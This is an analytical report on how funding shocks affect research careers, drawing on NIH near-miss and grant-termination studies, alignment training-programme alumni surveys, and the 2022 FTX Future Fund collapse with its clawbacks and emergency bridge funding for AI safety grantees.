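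### People who narrowly miss a grant

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compares 623 junior scientists whose applications for NIH R01 grants fell just below the funding threshold with 561 whose applications landed just above it. All of them applied between 1990 and 2005, within three years of their first NIH application. The two groups had similar publication records, experience and institutions beforehand. The winners then received an average of $1.3 million over five years.

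One year later, the share of near misses still active in the NIH system was 11.2% lower than among the narrow winners. In the seventh year, the gap was 11.8%. A second method, regression discontinuity, isolates the effect of the decision by using which side of the threshold a score falls on. With this method, the estimated added chance of permanently disappearing from the system within ten years was 12.6%.

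Wang and colleagues define this attrition as no longer applying for or receiving NIH grants, so a scientist who moved to a drug company, took a teaching job or ran a laboratory on a foundation's money would count as having left. The result shows that one rejection drives people away from the field's main funder, but not how many of them stopped doing research.

Wang and colleagues also found, however, that among the people who stayed, the near misses' papers were cited more than the narrow winners'. The two groups published about the same number of papers per person over the next ten years. But in the first five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were hits, defined as the top 5% by citations in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the narrow winners' papers. The near misses' papers also received 19% more citations in the first five years and 12% more in the next five.

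The obvious objection is that rejection may drive out the weaker scientists, which would raise the average of those who remain even if nobody improved. This would be survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by only the members who are left.

Selection could explain part of the gap. In a group of 100 near misses who publish equally often and have the same 13.3% hit rate as the winners, losing 12 people who would never have written a hit raises the rate among the other 88 to 15.1%. That extreme case still falls short of 16.1%. Leavers who would have published many papers and no hits could make up the difference, so Wang and colleagues removed narrow winners with the fewest hits and the most papers until both groups had lost the same share of people. The near misses' odds of producing a hit were still 17% higher.

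Some of the improvement therefore seems real, though its cause is unclear. Wang and colleagues checked whether the applicants who narrowly missed funding had changed topic, moved institution or found better collaborators, and none of these explained it. They also compared these applicants with others who had won comfortably and had much better records beforehand, and the two groups performed about equally well over the following ten years.

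Rejection may not have reduced the total number of hits. If 80 of every 100 narrow winners and 68 of every 100 near misses stayed active, and each active person published the same number of papers, the near misses' higher hit rate would give them about 3% more hits in total. A large field might accept losing people in exchange for those hits, but a community of a dozen could do so less easily, because hits don't replace the knowledge and supervision lost when people leave.

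The near misses could also apply to the NIH again. They received about $290,000 less NIH money per person than the winners in the first five years, but the difference disappeared in the second five. Researchers whose only funder has closed don't have that option. Wang and colleagues warn that they can't say how far the result extends beyond near misses, and that it doesn't justify putting obstacles in junior scientists' way.

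Haggerty and Fenton (2018), in *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators*, followed 1,496 scientists who won their first R01 or equivalent grant from the allergy and infectious diseases institute between 2003 and 2010. By 2016, 57% had won new funding of that kind and 43% had not. In NIH data, scientists drop out fastest four to five years after the first award, which is about when that award runs out. There was no funding shock, and everyone knew the end date years in advance. The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many would have left anyway. It is still a useful base rate, because it shows that many departures follow even a planned end to funding in a field with a functioning main funder.

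### The American cuts of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the NIH terminated grants that still had time and money left, a harsher step than delaying renewals. Oliveira, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers’ demographic groups*, counted 2,291 terminations between the end of February and late August. The grants were worth $5.08 billion, and the NIH withdrew the $2.45 billion that remained.

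| Position of grant holder | Grants terminated | Share of award withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Professor | 1,044 | 50.3% |
| Associate professor | 366 | 42.4% |
| Assistant professor | 251 | 33.2% |
| Postdoctoral fellow | 100 | 35.6% |
| Doctoral student or candidate | 279 | 30.2% |
| All others | 251 | 52.4% |

Oliveira and colleagues' counts don't establish their conclusion that the terminations hit early-career researchers disproportionately. Assistant professors, postdocs and doctoral students held 27% of the terminated grants, but the paper doesn't compare this with their share of all NIH grants. Full professors lost about 70% of the money, though a professor's grant often pays several junior people who don't appear in the table, so counting grant holders understates how many trainees the cuts affected.

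Several surveys have asked researchers about their careers, though mostly about their intentions. For *Federal Policy Changes and Career Stability Among NIH K-Award Recipients*, Shalev, Nowels and colleagues (2026) emailed 6,118 holders of K awards, which support scientists on the way to their first independent grant. Between April and June 2025, 1,904 of them replied, a response rate of 34% after allowing for undeliverable emails. Compared with a year earlier, 52% felt somewhat less likely to continue doing research and 18% felt much less likely. After adjustment for other characteristics, the odds of choosing "much less likely" were about 2.6 times as high for postdocs as for associate professors.

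Only 42% of respondents had experienced any disruption to their funding, so at least a quarter of all respondents felt less likely to stay in research even though their own money was still arriving. This fits the argument that a funding cliff starts to do harm when people see it coming. But saying in a survey that one may leave is much easier than leaving, and researchers angry about the cuts may have been more likely to reply.

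In a Boston Globe poll of NIH-funded scientists in Massachusetts, a third of respondents had laid off workers and more than one in six had lost researchers to institutions in other countries, according to Chemistry World's *US researchers are advising students not to enter academia*. The Globe and its polling partner contacted nearly 4,000 scientists, of whom 367 (about 9%) completed the survey (The Boston Globe, 2026). Scientists who had laid off staff may have been more likely to respond, or may have had no time to, so these shares could be too high or too low.

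Much of the money later came back. Grant Witness, a group that tracks federal research grants, estimated that the government had terminated, frozen or otherwise disrupted nearly 5,800 NIH grants since March 2025 (Wall Street Journal, 2026). Court orders and settlements had helped restore about 4,550 of them, or 78%. By the end of July 2026, the NIH said it had made more awards and promised more money than at the same point a year before.

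Individual researchers reported a slower recovery. Healthcare Brew's *A year into funding cuts, where do NIH researchers stand?* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 NIH grantees by the health news site STAT, in which 35% had got all their funding back after the initial cuts, 26% some of it and 27% none. The survey is older than the Journal's figures and counts people instead of grants, so the two don't contradict each other. Tham and colleagues found lasting departures even in a sample where the NIH restored every grant, since researchers may leave before the money returns.

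Even complete data on these researchers' later careers would be hard to interpret, because the government selected many of the grants for termination by topic. Fielding-Miller and colleagues wrote to 1,918 scientists with terminated grants and got 941 replies. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH grant terminations had outsized effect on minority researchers, data suggest*, nearly half of those who lost a grant on equity-related grounds were Black, Indigenous or other people of colour. Comparing scientists who lost grants with those who kept them would therefore mix the effect of losing money with differences in research topic and in the discrimination they already faced. Fielding-Miller also worries that scientists who can't or won't change topic will leave the field. An alignment researcher faces the same choice when their funder drops a whole category of work.

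Astrobiology is closer to alignment in size. *The Early Career Astrobiology Workforce Under Strain* (2026) surveyed early-career researchers and found that 68.6% said delayed or cancelled money from a government agency was affecting their careers, including every respondent in the survey's "junior scientists" group. This shows how widely a disruption can spread through a small field with few other sources of money, but the survey, like the K-award survey, recorded how people felt rather than where they went.

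### What alignment has counted

No dataset links alignment grants to tax records. The nearest equivalent is alumni surveys by training programmes, of which those from MATS are the most useful. In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed participants in its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of the respondents, 49% were employed or interning in AI alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. One person (1.4%) was working on making AI more capable.

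The response rate implies that about 157 people were eligible and about 85 did not reply. The 78% of respondents who worked in alignment amount to 56 people. The share among everyone eligible could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of the people who didn't reply worked in alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone cannot narrow the range, and people who have left a field have less reason to answer its questionnaires.

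Non-response can also hide departures. Suppose 80 of a programme's 100 alumni work in alignment, and 55% of those 80 answer a survey but only 20% of the others do. The programme gets 48 replies and reports that 92% of respondents are in the field. Then a funder collapses and 20 more people leave. At the same response rates, the programme gets 41 replies and reports 80%. The real share has fallen to 60%, but anyone who saw only the second survey would think the community was doing well.

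New cohorts can hide losses even if everyone answers the survey. Suppose a funding cliff drives half of a programme's 100 older alumni out of alignment, and the programme then trains 200 more people, 90% of whom work in alignment at the time of the next survey. That survey would find 77% of all alumni working in alignment, almost the same as the figure MATS reported. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses a later MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025. The survey's 123 respondents came from every cohort up to the eighth, with the most from the sixth, seventh and eighth. The paper cautions that participation was voluntary and that engaged and successful alumni were heavily over-represented.

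The timing of a survey also affects what it can show about who leaves. MATS now runs for 12 weeks and lets fellows apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, so a fellow who answers a survey during the extension is still funded by the programme. In one earlier follow-up, MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 scholars about five months after their programme. By then the scholars could describe their plans, but it was probably too soon to tell whether they could make a living from alignment research.

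The biggest problem is the lack of a comparison group. The 2024 survey took place after FTX's collapse, and some of the alumni had finished their training before the collapse and some after. But a headline figure for all four programmes cannot show how many people would have stayed had FTX survived. An alumni count may still be a fair measure of where the people who passed through a programme are now.

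The most exposed people in the survey are probably the 29% who were working independently, about 21 respondents. An independent researcher has no employer to cover a gap, and a person counted as working in alignment this month may have only three months of grant left. Some alumni could afford more financial risk than others. 30% said they would have joined MATS without the stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. People with savings or a supportive family can wait for the next grant round, so those still doing independent research after a gap may be the people who could most easily afford to wait, not necessarily the strongest researchers.

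Closures are a poor measure of lost research, though counting them would help a little. Timaeus would count as closed after its merger with Resolution, although its line of work continued. An organisation that dismissed three quarters of its researchers but stayed open would not count as closed. The count would also omit independent researchers.

Funders could produce far better evidence from records they already hold. The design Wang and colleagues used requires a list of applicants, their scores and a way to find out what they did next. Many alignment researchers have public profiles, so someone could look up applicants who scored just above and just below a fund's bar, including those who would never answer a survey. The study would need roughly 250 people on each side of the bar to have an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point difference in attrition. Several years of the Long-Term Future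 Fund's records might be enough, if its evaluators scored applications consistently and the fund's successor or host can share the records without identifying rejected applicants.

### Leaving a subfield without leaving alignment

Surveys that ask whether someone works "in alignment" are also too broad to detect the end of a small community. Imagine a group of 12 people who study agent foundations, and suppose its only funder leaves. A year later:

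| What they do now | People | Lost to agent foundations? | Lost to alignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same research, on savings or a new grant | 2 | no | no |
| Empirical work in a company's safety team | 5 | yes | no |
| Other research at an alignment non-profit | 3 | yes | no |
| Ordinary software work | 2 | yes | yes |

Ten of the 12 (83%) have left the subfield. Ten of the 12 also still work in alignment, so an alumni survey would show 83% retention in the field, which is higher than the figure MATS found for its own alumni. An alumni survey can therefore show high retention even when a research agenda has lost most of its researchers.

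Whether this attrition is a loss depends on the value of what people did before and what they do now. A researcher who joins a company's safety team may get more computing power, better data and a chance to influence systems that people use. Alignment as a whole has gained if the old agenda was making no progress, but if it was the only serious attempt at a neglected problem, the field has lost work that one more researcher using a popular method will not replace. Career data cannot settle this because they record where people went, not what the abandoned work would have found.

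Moving to a company can also be easier than moving back. Company researchers may not be free to publish, and their skills and contacts change as they work on other problems. An agent foundations researcher who has spent two years on language models could return when new money arrives, but would have to give up a salary and catch up with the subject. The alumni figures don't distinguish people who took a company job for a year from people who left their old agenda for good.

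### How far the biomedical results carry over

The 3-point effect that Tham and colleagues found is small. In a community of 12 people, it would amount to about a third of one person, which nobody would notice. It is also the effect of a delay in a system where the money eventually arrived, the university remained the employer and other laboratories nearby were still hiring. An alignment group whose main funder leaves has none of those guarantees, so a real cliff would probably have a much larger effect, though how much larger is guesswork.

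Wang and colleagues' 12% better reflects a true loss of funding, but it too comes from a field whose main funder was still running competitions. It also covers scientists who were already applying to lead a laboratory, whereas many of those at risk in alignment have just finished a three-month programme.

The finding that junior researchers suffer most should carry over fairly well to alignment, because the reason has little to do with biology. The person who holds the grant decides whom to keep, usually has a more secure post, and can spend a few months writing. The same pattern should appear inside alignment organisations, where a director can cut fellows and contractors before permanent staff. It may be worse for independent researchers, who are junior and also hold the grant themselves.

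Tham counted only NIH grants, so the contrast between laboratories with one grant and those with several does not show whether having several funders protects a group. The extra grants helped because money from the others was still available when one was delayed. The direct lesson for alignment is that a group with three grants from Coefficient Giving that end in different years would be better protected against a late decision than a group with one large grant. Its money would also last longer if Coefficient left, but eventually all three grants would end. Laboratories with several R01s were also twice as large, so size may account for some of their resilience.

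Alignment is likely to differ most in what people earn after a gap. People in Tham and colleagues' study who went through a gap and stayed in American jobs earned less than their peers. A machine learning researcher who leaves a non-profit for an AI company will often earn much more, which makes leaving less painful and more likely. A mathematician who has spent five years on the theory of agents, with few papers that a company would value, may fare more like a biomedical postdoc. A single average for "alignment researchers" would hide this difference. A funder that arrives a year after a cliff would have to match AI companies' salaries to get the machine learning researchers back.

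## The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in 2022

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022, was one of the largest funders of AI safety by that summer, and stopped work on 10 November. Its grantees lost their main funder within days, whereas the scientists in the NIH studies mostly had one that kept running, even when its money came late. Some FTX grantees then waited two years to learn whether they would have to repay money they had already received.

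### Eight months of grants

The Future Fund was part of the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In its launch announcement, the fund said it planned to give away at least $100 million that year and thought it could give up to $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Most of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, with large contributions from Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. All four were executives at FTX or its sister trading firm, Alameda Research, so grantees were effectively relying on a single donor, because one bankruptcy could end all four sources of funding.

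The fund's main aim for 2022 was to test ways of giving money away quickly. It held an open call for applications, which lasted three weeks. It also began regranting with 20 people in late February and expanded to more than 100 in early April, each with a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. Staff screened the regrantors' choices mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, usually within 72 hours, and made some large grants of their own. By mid-June 2022 the fund had made these grants and investments:

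| Channel | Awards | Total | Average | AI awards | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | $390,000 | 15 | $5 million |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million | 1 | $5 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million | $504,000 | 76 | $20 million |

(The totals don't add up exactly because of rounding.) The open call drew more than 1,700 applications, so about 4% succeeded.

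AI projects received 15% of the money but 29% of the awards, and regrantors chose 60 of the 76 projects. Across all causes, 119 awards of less than $50,000 totaled about $2 million, while 41 awards of at least $500,000 totaled $109 million. The small awards made up nearly half of all awards but less than 2% of the money. Another funder could have replaced them cheaply, but would first have had to find and assess more than a hundred recipients.

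*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the fund gave $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, slightly more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to the field in all of 2023. The estimate may be too high because it comes from a database of announced grants, some of which FTX may never have paid. It also excludes grants after 1 August, on the assumption that many later recipients had to return their money. The total depends, too, on what counts as safety research. The largest example in the survey is $5 million to Ought, which was building an AI research assistant called Elicit. A $1.5 million grant to Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, for alignment theory is more clearly safety research.

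### Starting projects on new money

On its website, the Future Fund offered to help professionals, academics and students "step away from their current line of work". In its launch announcement, the fund said it hoped to recruit founders for projects it wanted to exist, and was particularly keen on projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. On its application form, it asked how much money a project could use each year at its largest.

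The fund paid regrantors partly according to whether its own staff later supported projects the regrantors had funded first. This rewarded them for spotting promising work early, but it also gave them a reason to look for projects that would need more money later, so many recipients of a first grant could reasonably hope for a second.

After FTX collapsed, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, still had to meet the costs of an expansion that FTX had encouraged. Its head, Oliver Habryka, writes in *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* (Habryka, 2024) that FTX encouraged the organisation to "expand aggressively". Lightcone bought a hotel in Berkeley for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million turning it into a conference and research campus. FTX made no grant for the campus itself, but its encouragement was one reason why Habryka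 never planned for it to break even. Lightcone originally projected a shortfall of $1 million a year, to be met from donations. Mortgage interest was a further fixed cost of about $1 million a year.

Nobody has counted how many people left a job or a degree because of the Future Fund. Some would have moved into AI safety anyway, and others probably used the money for work they were already doing. But someone who gave up a permanent job in the summer of 2022 had much more to lose in November than someone who had taken a grant for a side project.

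### What grantees lost in November

In early November 2022, FTX's customers tried to withdraw more money than the exchange could pay. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*), and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In their resignation statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably fail to honour many of its commitments. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at Alameda, and a jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023.

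Korbinian Kettnaker was one of the people still waiting for a promised grant. He had begun a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, expecting $158,000 from the Future Fund for his fees and living costs. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) reports that his college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He found none, asked to put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February. The 81 days between the bankruptcy and his deadline were long enough to get an answer from a fund that makes small, quick grants, but not from a full round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

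Kettnaker is one student a journalist found, and his case doesn't show how many others left. Howcroft identified at least 20 researchers at leading universities with Future Fund grants of more than $100,000, and over $13 million in grants to university projects. Those figures include money FTX had already paid.

A grantee with a binding agreement could try to join FTX's other creditors, but in November 2022 nobody knew whether creditors would recover anything. The court approved a repayment plan worth about $16 billion in autumn 2024 (Wittenberg, 2025, *FTX's Billion-Dollar Lawsuits Linger As Creditors Regain Cash*). Even a successful claim would have been paid too late to cover a student's fees in January 2023.

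Other people lost money that they had expected but FTX had never promised. In June the fund was likely to make another $25 million of grants. It had also set aside more than $100 million for a regranting trial, which had used only $31 million, and thought the scheme should probably continue. If AI projects had kept their 15% share and the fund had reached its upper figure of $1 billion a year, they would have received $150 million a year. That figure was always optimistic, but any group that expected a renewal had made plans based on part of it. Grantees had no legal claim to this money, so the loss does not appear in the bankruptcy accounts.

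In a comment under Beckstead and colleagues' statement, Habryka explained that Lightcone had preferred FTX's money partly because this would leave other funders with more to spend elsewhere. If several grantees or funders reasoned this way, FTX's collapse left a funding gap larger than its own grants, because other donors had already committed their money to different projects.

The third group had received their grants but could no longer safely spend them. A clawback is a bankrupt estate's legal demand that recipients return money paid out before the bankruptcy. The threat alone shortens a recipient's runway, because the recipient can no longer count on the disputed money. The alignment group in the earlier runway example had 7.5 months left after losing its main funder. If half of its reserve might have to go back to an estate, it can count on less than four months, and it also has to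 pay a lawyer.

### How a clawback works

The bankruptcy placed FTX and more than 100 related companies under the protection of a court in Delaware. The estate, meaning the managers and lawyers acting for the bankrupt companies, had to collect as much as it could for the creditors. American law lets an estate look for that money in payments the companies made before they filed, using several kinds of claim:

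| Claim | Payments it can reach | What the estate must show | A charity's possible defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | The 90 days before the filing | An insolvent company favoured one creditor over the others | A gift does not repay a debt |
| Constructive fraud | Two years, or longer under some state laws | An insolvent company received too little in return | The protection for charitable gifts in section 548(a)(2) of the Bankruptcy Code |
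| Actual fraud | Two years, or longer under some state laws | The company intended to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors | The charity acted in good faith and gave something of value |

The 90-day period reached back to mid-August 2022, and many grantees at first worried most about that date. But the Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, so all of its grants fell within the two-year period.

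"Fraud" in these claims refers to what the bankrupt company did. A charity that knew nothing about it may still have to repay the money, because the company got nothing in return for its gift that its creditors can use. Loeb's *How the Collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's Crypto Empire Has Disrupted AI* (2022) quotes one of the law firm's partners, Jason Lilien, who thought that companies with FTX investments might be in a somewhat stronger position than charities. Those companies had given FTX shares in return.

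Congress created a protection for charitable gifts in bankruptcy, but it did not suit this case. Bloomberg Law's *Campaign Vendors Are the Next Clawback Targets in FTX Bankruptcy* explains that section 548(a)(2) can protect a charity against claims of constructive fraud, but not intentional fraud. It also covers only gifts from individuals, and much of the Future Fund's money came from companies. Some grantees were paid by the FTX Foundation, which was not among the bankrupt companies, but that gave them limited reassurance. An estate can also pursue later recipients of the money, although employees and suppliers who gave fair value in good faith have a strong defence.

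Habryka considers bankruptcy law "kind of broken" on this point, and notes that judges who ruled against charities have called for Congress to change it. A commenter disagreed, arguing that charities had at least got some value for their cause from the grants, while FTX's customers had got nothing, and that a very short look-back period would encourage a failing company to give away its creditors' money just before it collapsed. The second argument is hard to answer in a case like FTX's, where the payments at issue were only a few months old.

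A dispute usually starts with a letter from the estate demanding the money back. Letters cost very little, so the estate could send them even to people with small grants. If the two sides cannot settle, the estate files a complaint with the court, and a recipient who ignores it will probably lose by default. The estate had two years from the bankruptcy to file.

FTX announced a process for voluntary repayments in December 2022, but *Process for returning FTX funds announced* warned that grantees who used it should get a written release from further claims, or they might have to pay twice. Aceso Under Glass' *FTX, Golden Geese, and The Widow's Mite* is a first-person account by an individual grantee who tried to return the unspent part of the grant and got no reply from the estate. The grantee planned to give the money to Feeding America, a hunger charity, instead.

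### How the disputes ended

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, had received a $1.25 million grant. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and that it would set aside the full amount until it could return the money responsibly. It repaid the grant in 2024, less its legal and administrative expenses. ARC called the decision to return the money easy, because it had spent little of the grant and had other supporters who were happy to fill the gap. It thought the moral question was harder for groups that had already spent their grants on projects they would not otherwise have started.

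The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research groups, reported that it too had returned all of its FTX money after settlement talks. Effective Ventures, whose British and American charities housed many effective altruism projects, had far more to repay. According to *Habryka's Quick takes*, the American charity agreed to pay $22.5 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The British charity returned about $4.2 million. Effective Ventures assured its projects that they would not have to contribute. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was paying. If so, the field's largest funder was covering debts left by another funder.

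In 2023, FTX's lawyers also demanded information about $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco, had received. They had not yet claimed the money, but answering a demand for records still requires lawyers and staff time.

Lightcone had the longest public dispute with the FTX estate. It was then legally a project of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a charity that teaches reasoning skills. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), a court docket, shows that the estate sued CFAR and two Lightcone companies on 13 May 2024. The estate sought about $5 million. According to Habryka, Lightcone had received about $4 million in grants and spent almost all of it by the time FTX collapsed. The other $1 million was a deposit FTX had placed with a third party for a property purchase. Lightcone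 never owned the deposit, and Habryka could not understand why the estate had not simply collected it.

Lightcone held roughly $900,000 and had offered the estate about $700,000 of it, but the estate refused without a counter-offer. Habryka had not answered some of the estate's earlier messages, on the advice of several lawyers, and later thought this had probably been a mistake. He had asked other funders for money to settle, but Open Philanthropy declined and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover what Lightcone already owed.

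The two sides settled for $1.7 million, nearly two and a half times Lightcone's first offer. Habryka reports that Lightcone gave up around half of what it had received from FTX and spent another 15% on legal fees, leaving only about a third of the original funding. The case also took most of his energy for a year. Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's parent organisation supplied the $1.7 million, but part of it was an advance on future grants. FTX's collapse therefore also reduced what Lightcone could expect from a funder that was still operating. Tallinn expected to pay only half of any future grants recommended for Lightcone until the withheld half reached $1.29 million, which would take $2.58 million in recommendations.

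The FTX estate recovered about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without litigation, according to a court-appointed examiner's 2024 report. The estate's lawyers had a list of over 1,200 charitable donations and started with the largest. They concluded that recovering the smallest would cost more than it brought in, though some people with grants under $50,000 still received letters. The $70 million probably includes both Effective Ventures payments. If so, they make up nearly two fifths of it, and the other charities paid an average of less than $900,000 each.

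The $70 million was less than 0.5% of the value of FTX's eventual repayment plan, and it mattered far more to the charities than to the creditors as a group. But in early 2023 the estate could not know how much it would recover elsewhere, and it had no right to ignore money just because the people holding it were doing good work.

The FTX estate's deadline for filing new lawsuits passed in November 2024. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that the estate had apparently not extended the deadline, so grant recipients should be safe unless it had already sued them or they had agreed to give it more time. A demand letter alone did not extend the deadline. Recipients of small grants could usually avoid a lawsuit by doing nothing for two years, but they could not have relied on this in 2022.

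It is less clear whether larger recipients would have done better to hold out. *FTX Ends 6 Suits Over Political Donations In Ch. 11* (Wittenberg, 2025) reports that in July 2025 FTX agreed to drop suits against six political organisations over about $28.75 million in donations. The six may have settled privately, so they did not necessarily keep all the money. Lightcone fought and paid much more than it had first offered.

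### Why some grantees coped better

ARC and Lightcone differed most obviously in how much of their FTX money they had left. ARC could return its grant without closing a project. Lightcone had spent nearly everything on work FTX wanted to support, and was in debt until around the third quarter of 2023. A group that spends a grant quickly is usually doing what its funder hoped for, so ARC's ability to repay was partly luck. If FTX had collapsed a year later, ARC might have found its grant just as hard to repay.

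Having other supporters mattered at least as much. ARC had donors ready to replace the money, and Effective Ventures found someone to cover a bill of more than $26 million. Lightcone survived because Tallinn helped with the settlement and new donors contributed, including Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who each gave $1 million in 2023. Its annual budget still shrank from $8 million to $3 million, and it later lost Good Ventures' support as well. Kettnaker had no comparable backers and less than three months to find some. Some people in his position received emergency grants, but they had to compete for them with many other FTX grantees.

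Lightcone had also limited its exposure to FTX by choosing a different funder for its property loan. In a comment under Beckstead and colleagues' statement, Habryka explained that he would still take grants from people he thought immoral, but did not want to depend on FTX for years. He had warned colleagues that Bankman-Fried had a reputation for dishonesty, though nobody he spoke to expected fraud on such a scale. A loan from FTX would have given its estate a claim on the campus too. Few grantees could have made such a judgement, since most did not know Bankman-Fried or the people who had worked for him.

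Fraud made this collapse worse than most funders' exits would be. When a solvent foundation leaves, its grantees keep what they have been paid, and the foundation can give notice or make an exit grant. When a funder changes its priorities, a sudden loss of expected grants is therefore more typical than legal costs like Lightcone's. A single collapse is also not enough evidence to estimate how likely another is.

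The collapse's effect on careers is also hard to separate from the effect of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy. Public interest in AI rose sharply, and some researchers who would otherwise have left alignment may have stayed because of new jobs and donors. A similar collapse at a time of falling interest could drive out many more people.

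Most published accounts come from organisations that survived and had lawyers, or from individuals willing to write about their grants. People who went back to their old jobs without writing publicly about what happened are missing. The estate's list of donations would help trace people FTX had paid, but it would not include someone like Kettnaker, whose grant never arrived.

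## Bridge funding after the FTX collapse

Bridge funding is short-term money that lets people keep working while they look for longer-term funding. Three organisations offered it to the Future Fund's grantees in the weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022.

On 13 November, Nonlinear (2022), a small non-profit in the effective altruism movement, became the first to offer bridge funding, with grants of less than $10,000 for anyone who had been counting on Future Fund money. The application form took under ten minutes. Nonlinear promised to use only money unconnected with FTX, including its staff's own. The $10,000 limit was about two months of the stipend MATS paid in summer 2023, so a grant could pay someone's rent while they applied elsewhere, but not replace a year's salary. Nonlinear described its budget as small, and later closed the scheme and referred people to Open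 Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its announcement gives no number of applicants or awards.

### The larger emergency offers

On 16 November, Open Philanthropy opened its own call, *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, for people working on AI risk, biosecurity or longtermist community building (recruiting and supporting people who want to improve the long-run future). They could apply if FTX had never paid them, if they wanted to set FTX's money aside to return it, or if the collapse had hurt them in some other way. People whose money would still last a long time could also apply. According to one applicant, people were told on the form to attach what they had already sent to the Future Fund and write nothing new.

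Applying was easy, but Open Philanthropy held these projects to the same standard as its other longtermist grants, judging whether they were a cost-effective way to improve the long-term future. It promised to take the benefits of stability and continuity into account, but warned that a sizeable fraction of applications might fail. A project that lost its FTX grant through no fault of its own could therefore be rejected under a stricter standard than the one FTX had applied.

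Open Philanthropy prioritised urgent requests for clearly strong work. It aimed to answer less urgent requests within six weeks, though borderline ones could take longer. Someone who applied on the first day could have expected an answer by about 28 December. That was a month before the deadline that led to Kettnaker losing his place at Cambridge, although his doctorate may not have been within the scope of the call for applications.

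Some readers wanted Open Philanthropy to guarantee grantees against clawbacks as well, which it did not expect to do. One commenter explained that a guarantee could backfire, because an estate is more likely to sue, and less willing to settle cheaply, if it knows somebody rich will pay. But the same commenter noted that replacing money a grantee had set aside was also expensive, because it cost the full amount even if the estate never asked for anything back.

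Five months later another reader asked how many grants the programme had made, and no answer appears under the announcement. Berger mentions the programme in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* but gives no figures. The clearest figure is on an Open Philanthropy grant page, last updated in March 2024, which lists $753,162 for the career transition plans of an unstated number of former Future Fund grantees. If each received $25,000, the Long-Term Future Fund's median AI safety grant, that would be about 30 people. Open Philanthropy lists the programme's grants to organisations separately, so the total could be much larger.

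The Survival and Flourishing Fund expanded its speculation grants, which volunteers with individual budgets can make at any time of year. *SFF is doubling speculation rapid grant budgets* announced that Jaan Tallinn was doubling those budgets because of the "extraordinary need". The fund's *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source* (2022) put the total at about $10 million in December, shared among about 20 volunteers, up from $4 million when the programme began.

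Only charities and projects hosted by charities could receive this money, so most individuals had to look elsewhere. Applicants who had never dealt with FTX were also eligible, and the fund did not say how much went to those who had. A commenter understood that the next main round would not be increased to make up for this spending, so the fund was using part of that round's money early. This would help a charity about to miss payroll in January, but leave less for everyone a few months later.

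### Why Open Philanthropy paused

During the collapse, Open Philanthropy also paused most new longtermist commitments, including its AI grants. Holden Karnofsky, then its co-CEO, explained that many of FTX's grantees would come to Open Philanthropy, so it would have to reject a larger share of applicants. The field had also been growing before FTX failed and would need more money each year. Open Philanthropy's available capital had shrunk, partly because Meta shares had fallen, though Karnofsky said Meta was a smaller part of Moskovitz and Tuna's portfolio than some people assumed.

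During the pause, Open Philanthropy still honoured its existing commitments and paid to prevent damaging disruptions to its core grantees. It also kept making urgent grants that seemed highly likely to meet its new funding standard, especially small ones. These exceptions protected established groups, so the pause mostly affected new applicants and borderline renewals.

Karnofsky's readers disagreed about what to do with projects that had lost FTX funding. One proposed asking the Future Fund's former staff which grants they were most enthusiastic about and starting from that list, since they had already done the assessments. Another doubted that FTX had always chosen well. This reader thought that funding weak projects for a year or more could waste money if no other funder ever wanted them, and preferred three-month exit grants to help people move on.

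The pause ended around the end of December. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023), Karnofsky described how Open Philanthropy had set its new bar for grants. Team leads ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months by asking which of any two they would make if they could make only one. They also ranked some grants that FTX-associated funders had made. Karnofsky merged the lists, divided the result into tiers and compared the cost of funding each tier with what Open Philanthropy could afford to spend each year.

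To work that out, he asked how much yearly spending would use up the capital in 20 to 50 years. If capital earns a real return $r$ and must last $n$ years, the share of the initial capital a funder can spend each year is

$$w = \frac{r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

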